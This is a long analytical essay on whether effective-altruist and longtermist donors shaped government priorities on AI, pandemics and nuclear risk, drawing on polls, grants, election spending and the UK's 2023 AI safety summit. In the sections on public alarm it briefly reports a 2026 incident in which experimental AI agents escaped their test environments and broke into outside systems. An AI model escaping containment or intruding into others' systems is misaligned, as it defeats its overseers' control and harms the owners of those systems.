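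Government budgets have since moved away from the donors' priorities. In August 2025, while Open Philanthropy was expanding its biosecurity grants, the US health department cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Such vaccines are among the quickest defences against a new virus.

The effects of donor money and of world events are easiest to separate in nuclear policy. The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it would leave the field, so philanthropic funding was about to shrink. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and governments gave nuclear war far more attention than they had for decades. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, under a modernisation programme that began before longtermists gave much to the field. Governments' increased attention also did not lead to the policies donors favoured.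 Most nuclear philanthropy supports arms control and diplomacy, yet New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

### Britain's turn to frontier AI

The critics' strongest example is Britain's sudden interest in "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. According to a hostile opinion piece in Spiked, *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), the 62-page National AI Strategy that the government published in September 2021 had three paragraphs on existential risk, all on the last page. Two years later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.

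Ministers wrote in the 2021 strategy that they took the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence seriously. Spiked says the government of that year had sensibly thought the risk unlikely, and blames "tech-bro advisers" for the change. The strategy came out more than a year before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's release cannot explain all of the government's concern. Longtermist researchers were already advising officials by then and may have prompted the passage.

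The order of events in 2023 helps to sort out the causes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The government announces a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, partly to build up British capability in AI |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| June | Sunak announces the summit, and the investor Ian Hogarth becomes the taskforce's chair |
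| September | The government renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce and announces its advisory board |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place |

The companies' chief executives could reach the prime minister without a donor's help. The official account of their meeting, reproduced in the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Hogarth had published a warning about "God-like AI" in the Financial Times two months before his appointment. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) reports that when Sunak announced the summit, lawmakers were only beginning to work out how to respond to ChatGPT.

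The extinction statement is the clearest link to donors, since Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, which gathered the signatures, the year before. But the statement was influential because eminent scientists and the heads of the leading companies signed it, and most of them did not depend on Open Philanthropy. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT made ministers want advice quickly, and that donors had spent years supporting people who already had advice to offer.

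The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, looked for more direct influence in the backgrounds of the taskforce's members and identified two with strong ties to effective altruism. Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and led the Alignment Research Center, one of the taskforce's partner organisations. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, had received five grants totalling $2.34 million from effective altruist funders. The published version, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, says he had "personally received" the money. That wording is probably misleading, because academic grants of this size usually pay for a laboratory's students and equipment.

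The other two people The Citizens examined had ties to industry. Matt Clifford, Sunak's joint representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company that took money from two founders of DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, ran an institute in Montreal that had received $10 million from Google. The Citizens treated all four people as evidence of one combined influence. But if technology companies steered Britain towards distant risks to protect their current products, longtermist donors might have made little difference.

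Sunak announced the summit three months before the government named the advisory board in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report of 7 September. Christiano and Bengio therefore could not have brought about the summit as taskforce advisers, but they could have affected its agenda, which the government published later that month. Outsiders cannot rule out that they did, because the department did not tell Byline Times how it had handled possible conflicts of interest.

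The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* limited that agenda to two subjects: misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. Officials said they did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or job losses, but thought that existing international forums and national policies could deal with those better. They also had evidence from outside the longtermist world. The government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes a report that drew on intelligence assessments and concluded that generative AI would help attackers.

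The experts who reviewed the summit's main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, also held differing views. *Frontier AI* lists Christiano and Bengio as reviewers, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for challenging exaggerated claims about AI. Reviewers could only comment, so his inclusion is better evidence that officials heard a sceptic than that they took his advice.

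More than 100 civil society organisations, experts and campaigners rejected the government's choice in a letter published in Cantwell-Corn (2023), *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories, including UNI Global Union, complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI affects most, and called it "overly focused on speculation". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told Tech Monitor that current systems already cause harm through deepfakes and through discrimination in recruitment and public services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, his colleague Andrew Strait objected to the word "frontier" because it excluded the models people were already using.

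The summit gave some attention to present harms. Three of the four roundtables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, and the fourth covered AI's effects on society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* record that participants in the fourth called these effects "an existential threat to democracy". Whether one roundtable in four was enough depends on how urgent these harms are and whether other forums really were dealing with them.

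The best evidence that something lost out is the dismissal of an official advisory board. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* describes how ministers dismissed eight experts who had once been expected to scrutinise how public bodies use algorithms. They did so shortly before the summit, while Sunak was promoting AI safety. But the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the board had advised, carried on working. The taskforce's change of direction also shifted some attention from industrial policy to safety, since ministers had set it up partly to help Britain build and use AI.

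Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The Labour government that replaced his kept the institute, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics can fairly call that a loss for work on present harms. But the ministers responsible were from another party and emphasised crime and national security, so the donors of 2023 were a distant cause.

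### The crowding-out argument

Crowding out means that one risk gains official attention at the expense of another. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, said in June 2023 that a science-fiction narrative was distracting people from problems they could start on immediately. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico there was a push to treat long-term risk as the only thing that mattered. He asked what the claims were based on and how likely the feared outcomes were. If they are very unlikely, time spent on them is wasted even if it takes no time away from other risks.

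AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based non-profit, goes further, arguing that longtermism makes crowding out almost inevitable. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) note that many longtermists compare actions by multiplying the chance of an outcome by its value. Suppose a policy lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, and a quadrillion people could live in the future. The policy then saves a billion lives on average, more than any hospital or anti-discrimination law could. They conclude that the longtermist framework "is designed to override" concern for present harms, and that rights such as dignity, which are hard to quantify, are left out of the calculation.

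This is a fair description of what some longtermists believe. In *The Long View*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley argue that anyone who wants to do the most good should put effects on the distant future first. But such beliefs explain what governments do only if officials reason the same way, and there is little sign that they do. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes leaves out future generations altogether. As evidence, Loi and colleagues cite the fellow whom Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship placed with Senator Heinrich. That placement shows that a donor-funded adviser had access to a senator, but not that either of them used longtermist reasoning.

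They also argue that human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against existential threats. A longtermist who found that plausible would want to protect human rights now, so longtermism need not conflict with concern for present harms as much as they suggest.

Academic work on AI narratives has not shown that ideas changed government decisions. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that stories of inevitable doom, inevitable progress or inevitable injustice all narrow the options that governments consider. They compared three manifesto-style texts, one for each kind of story, rather than government records such as laws, budgets or ministers' diaries. They claim only that such stories have the "potential" to enter policymaking.

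Government and foundation actions since 2023 count somewhat against the claim that concern about extinction crowded out present harms in AI policy. Biden's order on AI, which RAND helped to draft, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic misuse. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that mainly concerned AI's present effects. In 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Governments and foundations clearly did not ignore present harms, though these might have received even more attention without the talk of extinction.

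### Experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument directly. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not tone.

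Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If existential risk distracts people from present harms, those who read about it should rate these harms lower than the control group does.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in ratings of present harms after existential-risk headlines |
|---|---|---|
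| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on 10-point scales |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability up 0.12 on a 5-point scale; impact up 0.11 and likelihood up 0.07 on 10-point scales |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, only the February result was statistically significant, and it went against the distraction argument. The fall in perceived impact in May would have supported the argument, but its adjusted p-value of 0.051 just missed the 0.05 threshold. The fall also did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and every participant rated every type of outcome. Participants had evidently taken in the headlines, because reading them made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Even so, people in every group thought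 present harms more likely than existential ones.

Some advocates have treated this as settling the question. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong essay, concluded that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

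Her caution is justified, because a participant can rate every danger ten out of ten, while a legislator has a limited number of hearings to divide among them. Suppose a committee holds 20 hearings a year, two of them on AI, both about discrimination. After a campaign about catastrophic risk, it still holds 20, but six are on AI, three about discrimination and three about catastrophe. Critics can say that catastrophe crowded out discrimination, which fell from all of the AI hearings to half. Advocates can say that interest in one risk helped the other, because discrimination gained a hearing. Both would be right, but the four additional AI hearings would have replaced four on other subjects, such as flooding or farm policy.

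The participants also read a few headlines only once, whereas a senator may hear about the same risk every week from a fellow, a think tank and a witness who are all supported by one donor. The effect may not show up in public opinion anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long, while nearer harms such as job losses raise more concern. If they are right, donors who fund warnings of catastrophe are more likely to influence a few officials than millions of voters.

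Surveys of officials would help, but those available do not isolate the effect of donors. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, but ChatGPT was released between them, so any change might be due to ChatGPT instead of advocacy. Local officials also do not set national priorities. A better study would compare congressional offices that received a donor-funded fellow with offices that interviewed one but did not get one. Researchers could count each office's bills, hearings and written questions on each subject before and after the fellowships began. If offices with fellows did more on engineered pandemics and less on ordinary public health, while the others did not change, that would be good evidence of crowding out.

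### The reply that donors choose neglected risks

Funders answer that they pick these risks because governments neglect them. Lord Kerslake, a former head of the British civil service, and the archivist Christine Wagg made the general case in *The Long View*. They argue that politicians have to please people who are alive and can vote, while charities can look further ahead and fill the gaps. Their model is George Peabody, a nineteenth-century financier who built housing for London's poor before governments did. They want philanthropists to take risks that "create the political will" for government to follow. This is close to the influence that critics say donors have, but Kerslake and Wagg approve of it.

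Advocates add that a severe enough danger deserves attention even if it is improbable. *Big bang, low bar* defends this principle against *Nature*'s editors, who had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A government that prepares only for probable disasters will not be ready for the worst ones. But the principle does not settle how much attention each improbable disaster should get, and officials have to choose among several.

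If donors seek out risks that governments ignore, official interest in those risks has more room to rise than to fall, even without grants. An increase after the first grant is therefore weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Whether a risk counts as neglected also depends on how it is defined. Britain had ranked pandemic influenza among its gravest threats since 2008, so pandemics in general were not neglected in its official rankings, though an engineered virus might have been.

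The reply can be tested in two ways. Donors who care about neglect should shift their money once governments take a risk seriously. If they keep increasing their funding for that risk, they must have another motive. The reply would also fail as a defence if budgets showed that officials had funded work on the new risks by cutting protection against better-established dangers, because that would have created a new gap.

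AI grants are becoming the hardest for the funders to defend on grounds of neglect. AI was neglected in 2021, when it got three paragraphs in a British strategy. Governments have since set up institutes to study it, yet Coefficient is still increasing its AI grants, to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. The funders can reply that the technology is advancing faster than governments are responding, which may well be true. But that reply depends on their estimate of the danger from AI as well as on neglect. Supervolcanoes are also neglected, and are still missing from Britain's public risk register, but no donor is offering a billion dollars to get them added.

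## Whether donors manufactured public alarm, and how industry spending compares

Officials respond to voters as well as advisers, so a donor could change a government's priorities by frightening the public, without funding any briefings. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused longtermist donors of doing this. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from effective altruist billionaires, whose network he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

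Sacks said that donors caused the fear and implied that it is baseless. Grant records and polls can help test the first claim, but the second depends on how dangerous AI is.

### The accusation and its evidence

Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into AI existential risk. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but "also poses some unprecedented risks", and that it funded "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them.

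Sacks's $1 billion figure is a poor measure of propaganda because it includes money for studying or reducing the risk as well as publicising it. Much of the money paid for technical research that the public never sees. Donors also fund some public communication, including most of the budget of the news site Transformer, but Sacks did not count that spending separately.

His comparison with China is even weaker. The numbers come from an Ipsos survey that asked about AI "products and services", not extinction, and was republished in Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025. The Canadian figure was 40% and the Dutch figure 36%, so Americans were typical of rich Western countries, most of which received far less of the donors' money. The American figure had also risen by four points since 2022. Ipsos's Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the Chinese population, and they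 live under a government that censors the press and promotes AI.

The attacks became much louder in September 2026, after several AI company leaders called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Trump told Nvidia's chief executive "the whole thing is a hoax" and that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported that Trump's allies also singled out Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the face of "doomerism". These attacks added little evidence about why the public was worried.

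Writing in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student publication, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated AI slowdown. His article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, starts with the disclosure by OpenAI and Hugging Face on 21 July 2026 that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems. Two days later, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require an AI "kill switch". A week after the disclosure, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development.

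Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter. Wang linked Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through their past jobs, a forum account, a conference talk and political donations, and linked Encode to it through funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This is decent evidence that donor-funded groups helped turn a news event into a political demand, as advocacy groups of every kind try to do, but poor evidence of premeditation, since the donors did not make OpenAI's agents break out. Plans or drafts from before 21 July would support that charge much better than employment histories do. Many of the employees who signed also had a financial reason not to, because a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares.

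### Grants and polls over time

If donors' money produced the public's fear of AI, that fear should have grown roughly as the money did. Two long-running polls allow a crude check. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. YouGov has asked how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. The share who were "very" or "somewhat" concerned was 46% in YouGov's April 2023 survey, 43% in its November 2023 survey, and 36% in late 2024, as MarketingProfs reported.

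| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | Open Philanthropy's AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 46%, then 43% | – |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% | $168 million |
| 2025 | 50% | – | $351 million |
| 2026 | 52% | – | $1 billion or more (expected) |

Polls on AI show a pattern that a steadily growing propaganda campaign should not have produced. General concern about AI jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and has barely moved since, although the largest donor expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024. Fear of extinction from AI fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then began to rise again, according to YouGov, in the year that Open Philanthropy doubled its commitments. Gallup (2026), polling with Bentley University, found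 that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026.

Sacks could reply, somewhat plausibly, that grants take years to have an effect, so money spent before 2023 might have caused that year's jump. YouGov's April 2023 survey came less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The institute's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and one of the donors Weiss-Blatt names. In Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, at least for a short time. Donor-funded warnings probably added to the alarm of 2023. But the fear of extinction then faded while the donors kept giving, so the warnings alone do not seem to have had a lasting effect.

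A better test would compare public concern in otherwise similar towns or states where donor-funded groups did and did not advertise. Without that comparison, researchers can't rule out that donors raised concern by two or three points.

### Who paid for the polls

The poll most often quoted in 2026 came from Politico, which reported in September that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so only 37% rated the risk above moderate. Still, 60% of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk in the poll, which was taken over the same few days that he called the idea a hoax.

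Public First, a London firm, ran the poll of 2,064 adults for Politico. The firm is separate from Public First Action, an American advocacy group that has received $20 million from Anthropic.

The other prominent polls of that autumn also came from news organisations and universities. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Both sponsors might want a striking headline, but neither depends on longtermist donors for income.

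Safety groups commission polls too. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans think it very likely that advanced AI will seriously harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition makes the statement easier to agree with. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, publishes detailed tables such as *AI Crosstabs* (2026), so sceptics can check the wording and the sample. Public alarm would still be evident without the advocacy groups' polls, because Quinnipiac's figure is higher than the Future of Life Institute's.

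A poll's wording may matter more than who paid for it. A comment on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that YouGov's question can be read in two ways. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might still be "very concerned" about it because it would be so terrible. This makes YouGov's percentages a poor guide to how many people expect a catastrophe, though the trend is still useful because the wording stayed the same.

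Critics of the administration have also misread the polls. Forlini cites the Politico poll to suggest that anti-AI feeling has grown since officials began attacking effective altruism. But a single poll cannot show growth, and Public First conducted this one on 13–15 September, just as the attacks were intensifying.

### Jobs, accidents and warnings from the companies

Most people who distrust AI have reasons that longtermist donors seldom talk about. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry more about cheating, bias and job losses than about extinction. Polls largely support him on jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March, before the summer's incidents, that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026)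 found that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

Local anger at data centres is another cause with little connection to existential risk. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026.

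The fear of losing control of AI has more to do with the donors' message, but it had other sources in 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' computers. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that a researcher resigned from Anthropic the week before the Politico poll and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Amodei then called for AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. These executives can get on television without donor funding. About half of Americans thought such leaders believed their own warnings, while 26% suspected a marketing stunt.

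Donors may have had an indirect influence, because for years they paid to train people who now work at these companies and worry about their products. If so, donors helped decide who was working there when the technology began to look dangerous, which is very different from running a publicity campaign to invent a danger.

Public fear of AI does not always give politicians a reason to act. In June, Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. In November, 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two questions are too different to measure a change, and the exit poll reminded voters of the subject before they answered.

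### The genetic fallacy

Even if Sacks were right that donors had caused all the alarm, AI could still be dangerous. Rejecting a claim because of its origin, without looking at the evidence for it, is the genetic fallacy. Adelstein objected to this reasoning when he told Roytburg that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

Sam Bankman-Fried paid for advocacy on pandemic prevention with money from a fraudulent business, but his fraud has no bearing on how likely a pandemic is. Foundations also helped pay for publicity in 1983 about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Opponents of disarmament could fairly distrust the publicity, but they had to look at climate models to find out whether the theory was true. Some models in 1986 predicted milder cooling than the first estimates, but newer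 ones since 2007 have again predicted severe effects.

When an official cannot check the evidence behind a warning, the issuing group's funding affects how much weight she should give it. Suppose she thinks a risk is equally likely to be serious or minor. A donor-funded group would issue a warning 90% of the time if the risk were serious and 80% of the time if it were minor, because its funder expects warnings. Its warning should raise her estimate that the risk is serious from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. An independent laboratory would issue a warning 60% of the time if the risk were serious and 10% of the time if it were minor, so its warning should raise her estimate to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. The funded group's warning is very weak evidence, but it gives her no reason to lower her estimate.

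The same reasoning applies to the critics. Sacks runs a venture capital firm and has long favoured light regulation of technology. Forlini reports that the administration fears a slowdown would hurt a stock market that depends on AI shares, and would help China. An official should therefore give little weight to their assurances that the danger is a hoax, but their interests do not show that they are wrong about the danger or the donors. The China comparison fails because of the questions Ipsos asked and the answers other countries gave, regardless of who proposed it.

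### Election spending in 2026

Critics who describe one rich network of safety donors leave out industry spending. The largest industry group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Industry super PACs mainly want one national law that overrides the states' AI rules, according to The Next Web (2026).

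| | Industry side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by the best-known group | More than $140 million (Leading the Future and affiliates, April) | $80 million (Public First Action, June) |
| Super PAC spending by the spring | $8.2 million | $3.6 million |
| Super PAC spending by 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million, including AI populists |

The groups themselves supplied the fundraising totals, which appear in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The spending totals come from Transformer's tracker, and Gage gives the November version. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, took the November figures from public Federal Election Commission filings.

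Industry had raised more, but the safety side and its allies spent about 61% of the money that reached federal races. Curi attributes part of the reversal to Brockman withdrawing a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff, and to Leading the Future still having more than $31 million in hand at the end of June. Unspent money can still have influence, because a candidate who fears an attack may keep quiet about regulation. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, said he began giving because of this fear. Leading the Future replied that any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, so people who were serious about safety should build a broad coalition.

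Only part of the $44.4 million is longtermist money, because the total includes spending by AI populists, who are more concerned with the power of technology companies than with the far future. Guardrails Alliance, one of their groups, draws its support from technology workers. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, started a separate super PAC that spent nearly $2 million supporting Alex Bores, a New York candidate who favoured regulation, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The industry total is incomplete because Meta and Google have funded super PACs in state races, and those PACs do not report to the federal commission.

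AI companies are on both sides of this contest. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, told Michigan Public that it "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a quarter of what the safety group says it has raised. Wang overstates that share by calling Anthropic the group's primary funder, but it is large enough that the group is hardly independent of the industry.

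### Lobbying and the counterweight argument

Federal lobbying reports show a clearer advantage for the companies. For 2024, Meta reported spending $24.4 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta's total covers every subject it lobbied on, including children's safety and tax, so only part of it concerned AI.

Lobbying reports omit most of what longtermist donors pay for. American law bars private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying, and neither a think tank's research nor a congressional fellow's stipend counts as lobbying. Open Philanthropy's $351 million in AI commitments for 2025 was about 14 times what Meta spent on lobbying in 2024, but much of that money was for technical research. The reports also omit the companies' advertising and gifts to think tanks, so which side appears to spend more depends on what is counted.

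Defenders of the donors often argue that without their spending, officials would hear mostly from companies with products to sell. The argument is reasonable for AI and for nuclear weapons, where defence contractors spend well over $100 million a year on federal lobbying across all their interests. It works less well for pandemics, because no comparable industry was campaigning against prevention when Bankman-Fried's PAC spent $24 million on candidates who supported it.

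Even where donors face a powerful industry, its spending does not answer the earlier complaints about them. Meta's spending does not excuse a witness who leaves out a $20 million grant. A senator who hears from an OpenAI investor and then from a Coefficient grantee has heard two opinions on AI, both funded by people who made fortunes in technology, but has not heard from the flood engineer.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profits

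In 2025 OpenAI used the courts to find out who was funding its critics. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional company, and OpenAI suspected that he was also behind some of the non-profits that opposed the plan. Its lawyers sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven of these non-profits, including Encode and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

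Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode had supported, and information about Musk. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, also denied taking Musk's money and said he would have told OpenAI so if it had asked.

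Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to support Musk by filing a brief in the case, so it was fair to ask who funded it and whether it had coordinated with him. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, disagreed publicly, writing that "this doesn't seem great".

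Kwon had good grounds for asking about Musk. An outside group that takes sides in a lawsuit should expect questions about whether one of the parties is paying it, and a decade earlier Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena. But OpenAI did not need a non-profit's messages about a state bill to find out whether Musk had funded the group. Demands that broad are expensive for a small group to answer, and they can discourage critics whether or not they uncover a hidden donor. Wang later identified several of Encode's funders from the list on Encode's website.

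## Democratic legitimacy

Some critics object to donor-funded advocacy because it gives donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whom nobody elected, more say than other citizens over which disasters a government prepares for. These critics would object even if every group named its donors, no donor owned shares in an AI company and every warning proved accurate. Democratic legitimacy depends on whether citizens, as equals, can authorize and contest how people hold and use power over public decisions.

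### The argument from political equality

Spelled out, the objection is:

1. A government that ranks catastrophic risks commits public money and powers by doing so.
2. Citizens should have roughly equal opportunities to influence choices of that kind.
3. Concentrated giving offers a few donors far greater opportunities than everyone else has.
4. The donors' influence is therefore illegitimate, even if they are right about the risks and disclose everything.

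The claim about money and powers is the least controversial, though a government can rank a risk highly without committing to do much about it. Britain ranked pandemic influenza highly but still ran short of protective equipment in 2020.

In *The Effective Altruist’s Political Problem*, Lechterman (2020) defends equal opportunity with an argument from the philosopher Daniel Viehoff, who holds that fairness in a debate means setting aside arbitrary advantages. On this view, a man with a loud voice should not shout down his opponents at a town meeting, and a wife should not run the household because she earns more than her husband, since neither a loud voice nor a higher salary makes a person's opinion more credible. Lechterman thinks wealth is the same kind of advantage, and that a donor who uses it to win a political argument, however good his motives, treats his opponents as obstacles instead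 of people to reason with.

Lechterman's main example is American schools. From the late 1990s, the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations promoted competition and performance-based evaluation in public education. They set up advocacy groups, helped elect sympathetic officials and made conditional grants to schools that were short of money. Ordinary Americans were much less keen on market-style reforms than the wealthy, but Lechterman argues that they lacked the money and organisation to be heard. He probably underrates the teachers' unions, which are well funded and well organised.

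Catastrophic-risk donors have used several of the same methods, but unlike with schools, most citizens had no views on engineered pandemics for donors to override. The donors' advantage came more from setting the agenda than from overpowering opponents.

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that large gifts can damage equality between citizens even when they do good, because they give rich people power over outcomes that the public should control. She also objects to paternalism, in which donors substitute their own judgement for the recipients'. Paternalism is a bigger worry in foreign aid than in pandemic policy, where donors usually want to persuade a government rather than manage people's lives.

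Lechterman credits her with pressing an objection to his view. Poor people already live under others' power, so a donor who relieves their poverty may leave them less dominated than before. The same could be true of a donor who helps prevent a pandemic, since pandemics fall hardest on the poor. Lechterman replies that donors should still choose the more respectful way to help if there is one. He allows exceptions in dire emergencies, and longtermist donors think they are facing one.

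### Elected officials and rival lobbies

The easiest reply is that elected officials still decide, and a donor whose proposals they can reject does not rule anyone. Congress did not approve the $30 billion for pandemic prevention that Sam Bankman-Fried's money had helped to promote, and voters in Oregon rejected the candidate he backed.

This is a good answer to the claim that donors buy laws, but a weaker one to the equality argument, which concerns the opportunity to influence decisions as well as success in doing so. Donors who lose votes can still set the agenda. Voters can punish a minister for a bad pandemic plan, but they are unlikely to punish her for never hearing the case for flood defences, because they will not know that she didn't hear it.

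Defenders also point out that drug companies, farmers, churches and trade unions all lobby, and argue that if unequal influence makes advocacy illegitimate, hardly any advocacy is legitimate. Critics can accept much of this and say that drug companies should have less influence too. They can also distinguish a union, whose money comes from many members who can leave or replace their leaders, from a foundation that answers to a married couple.

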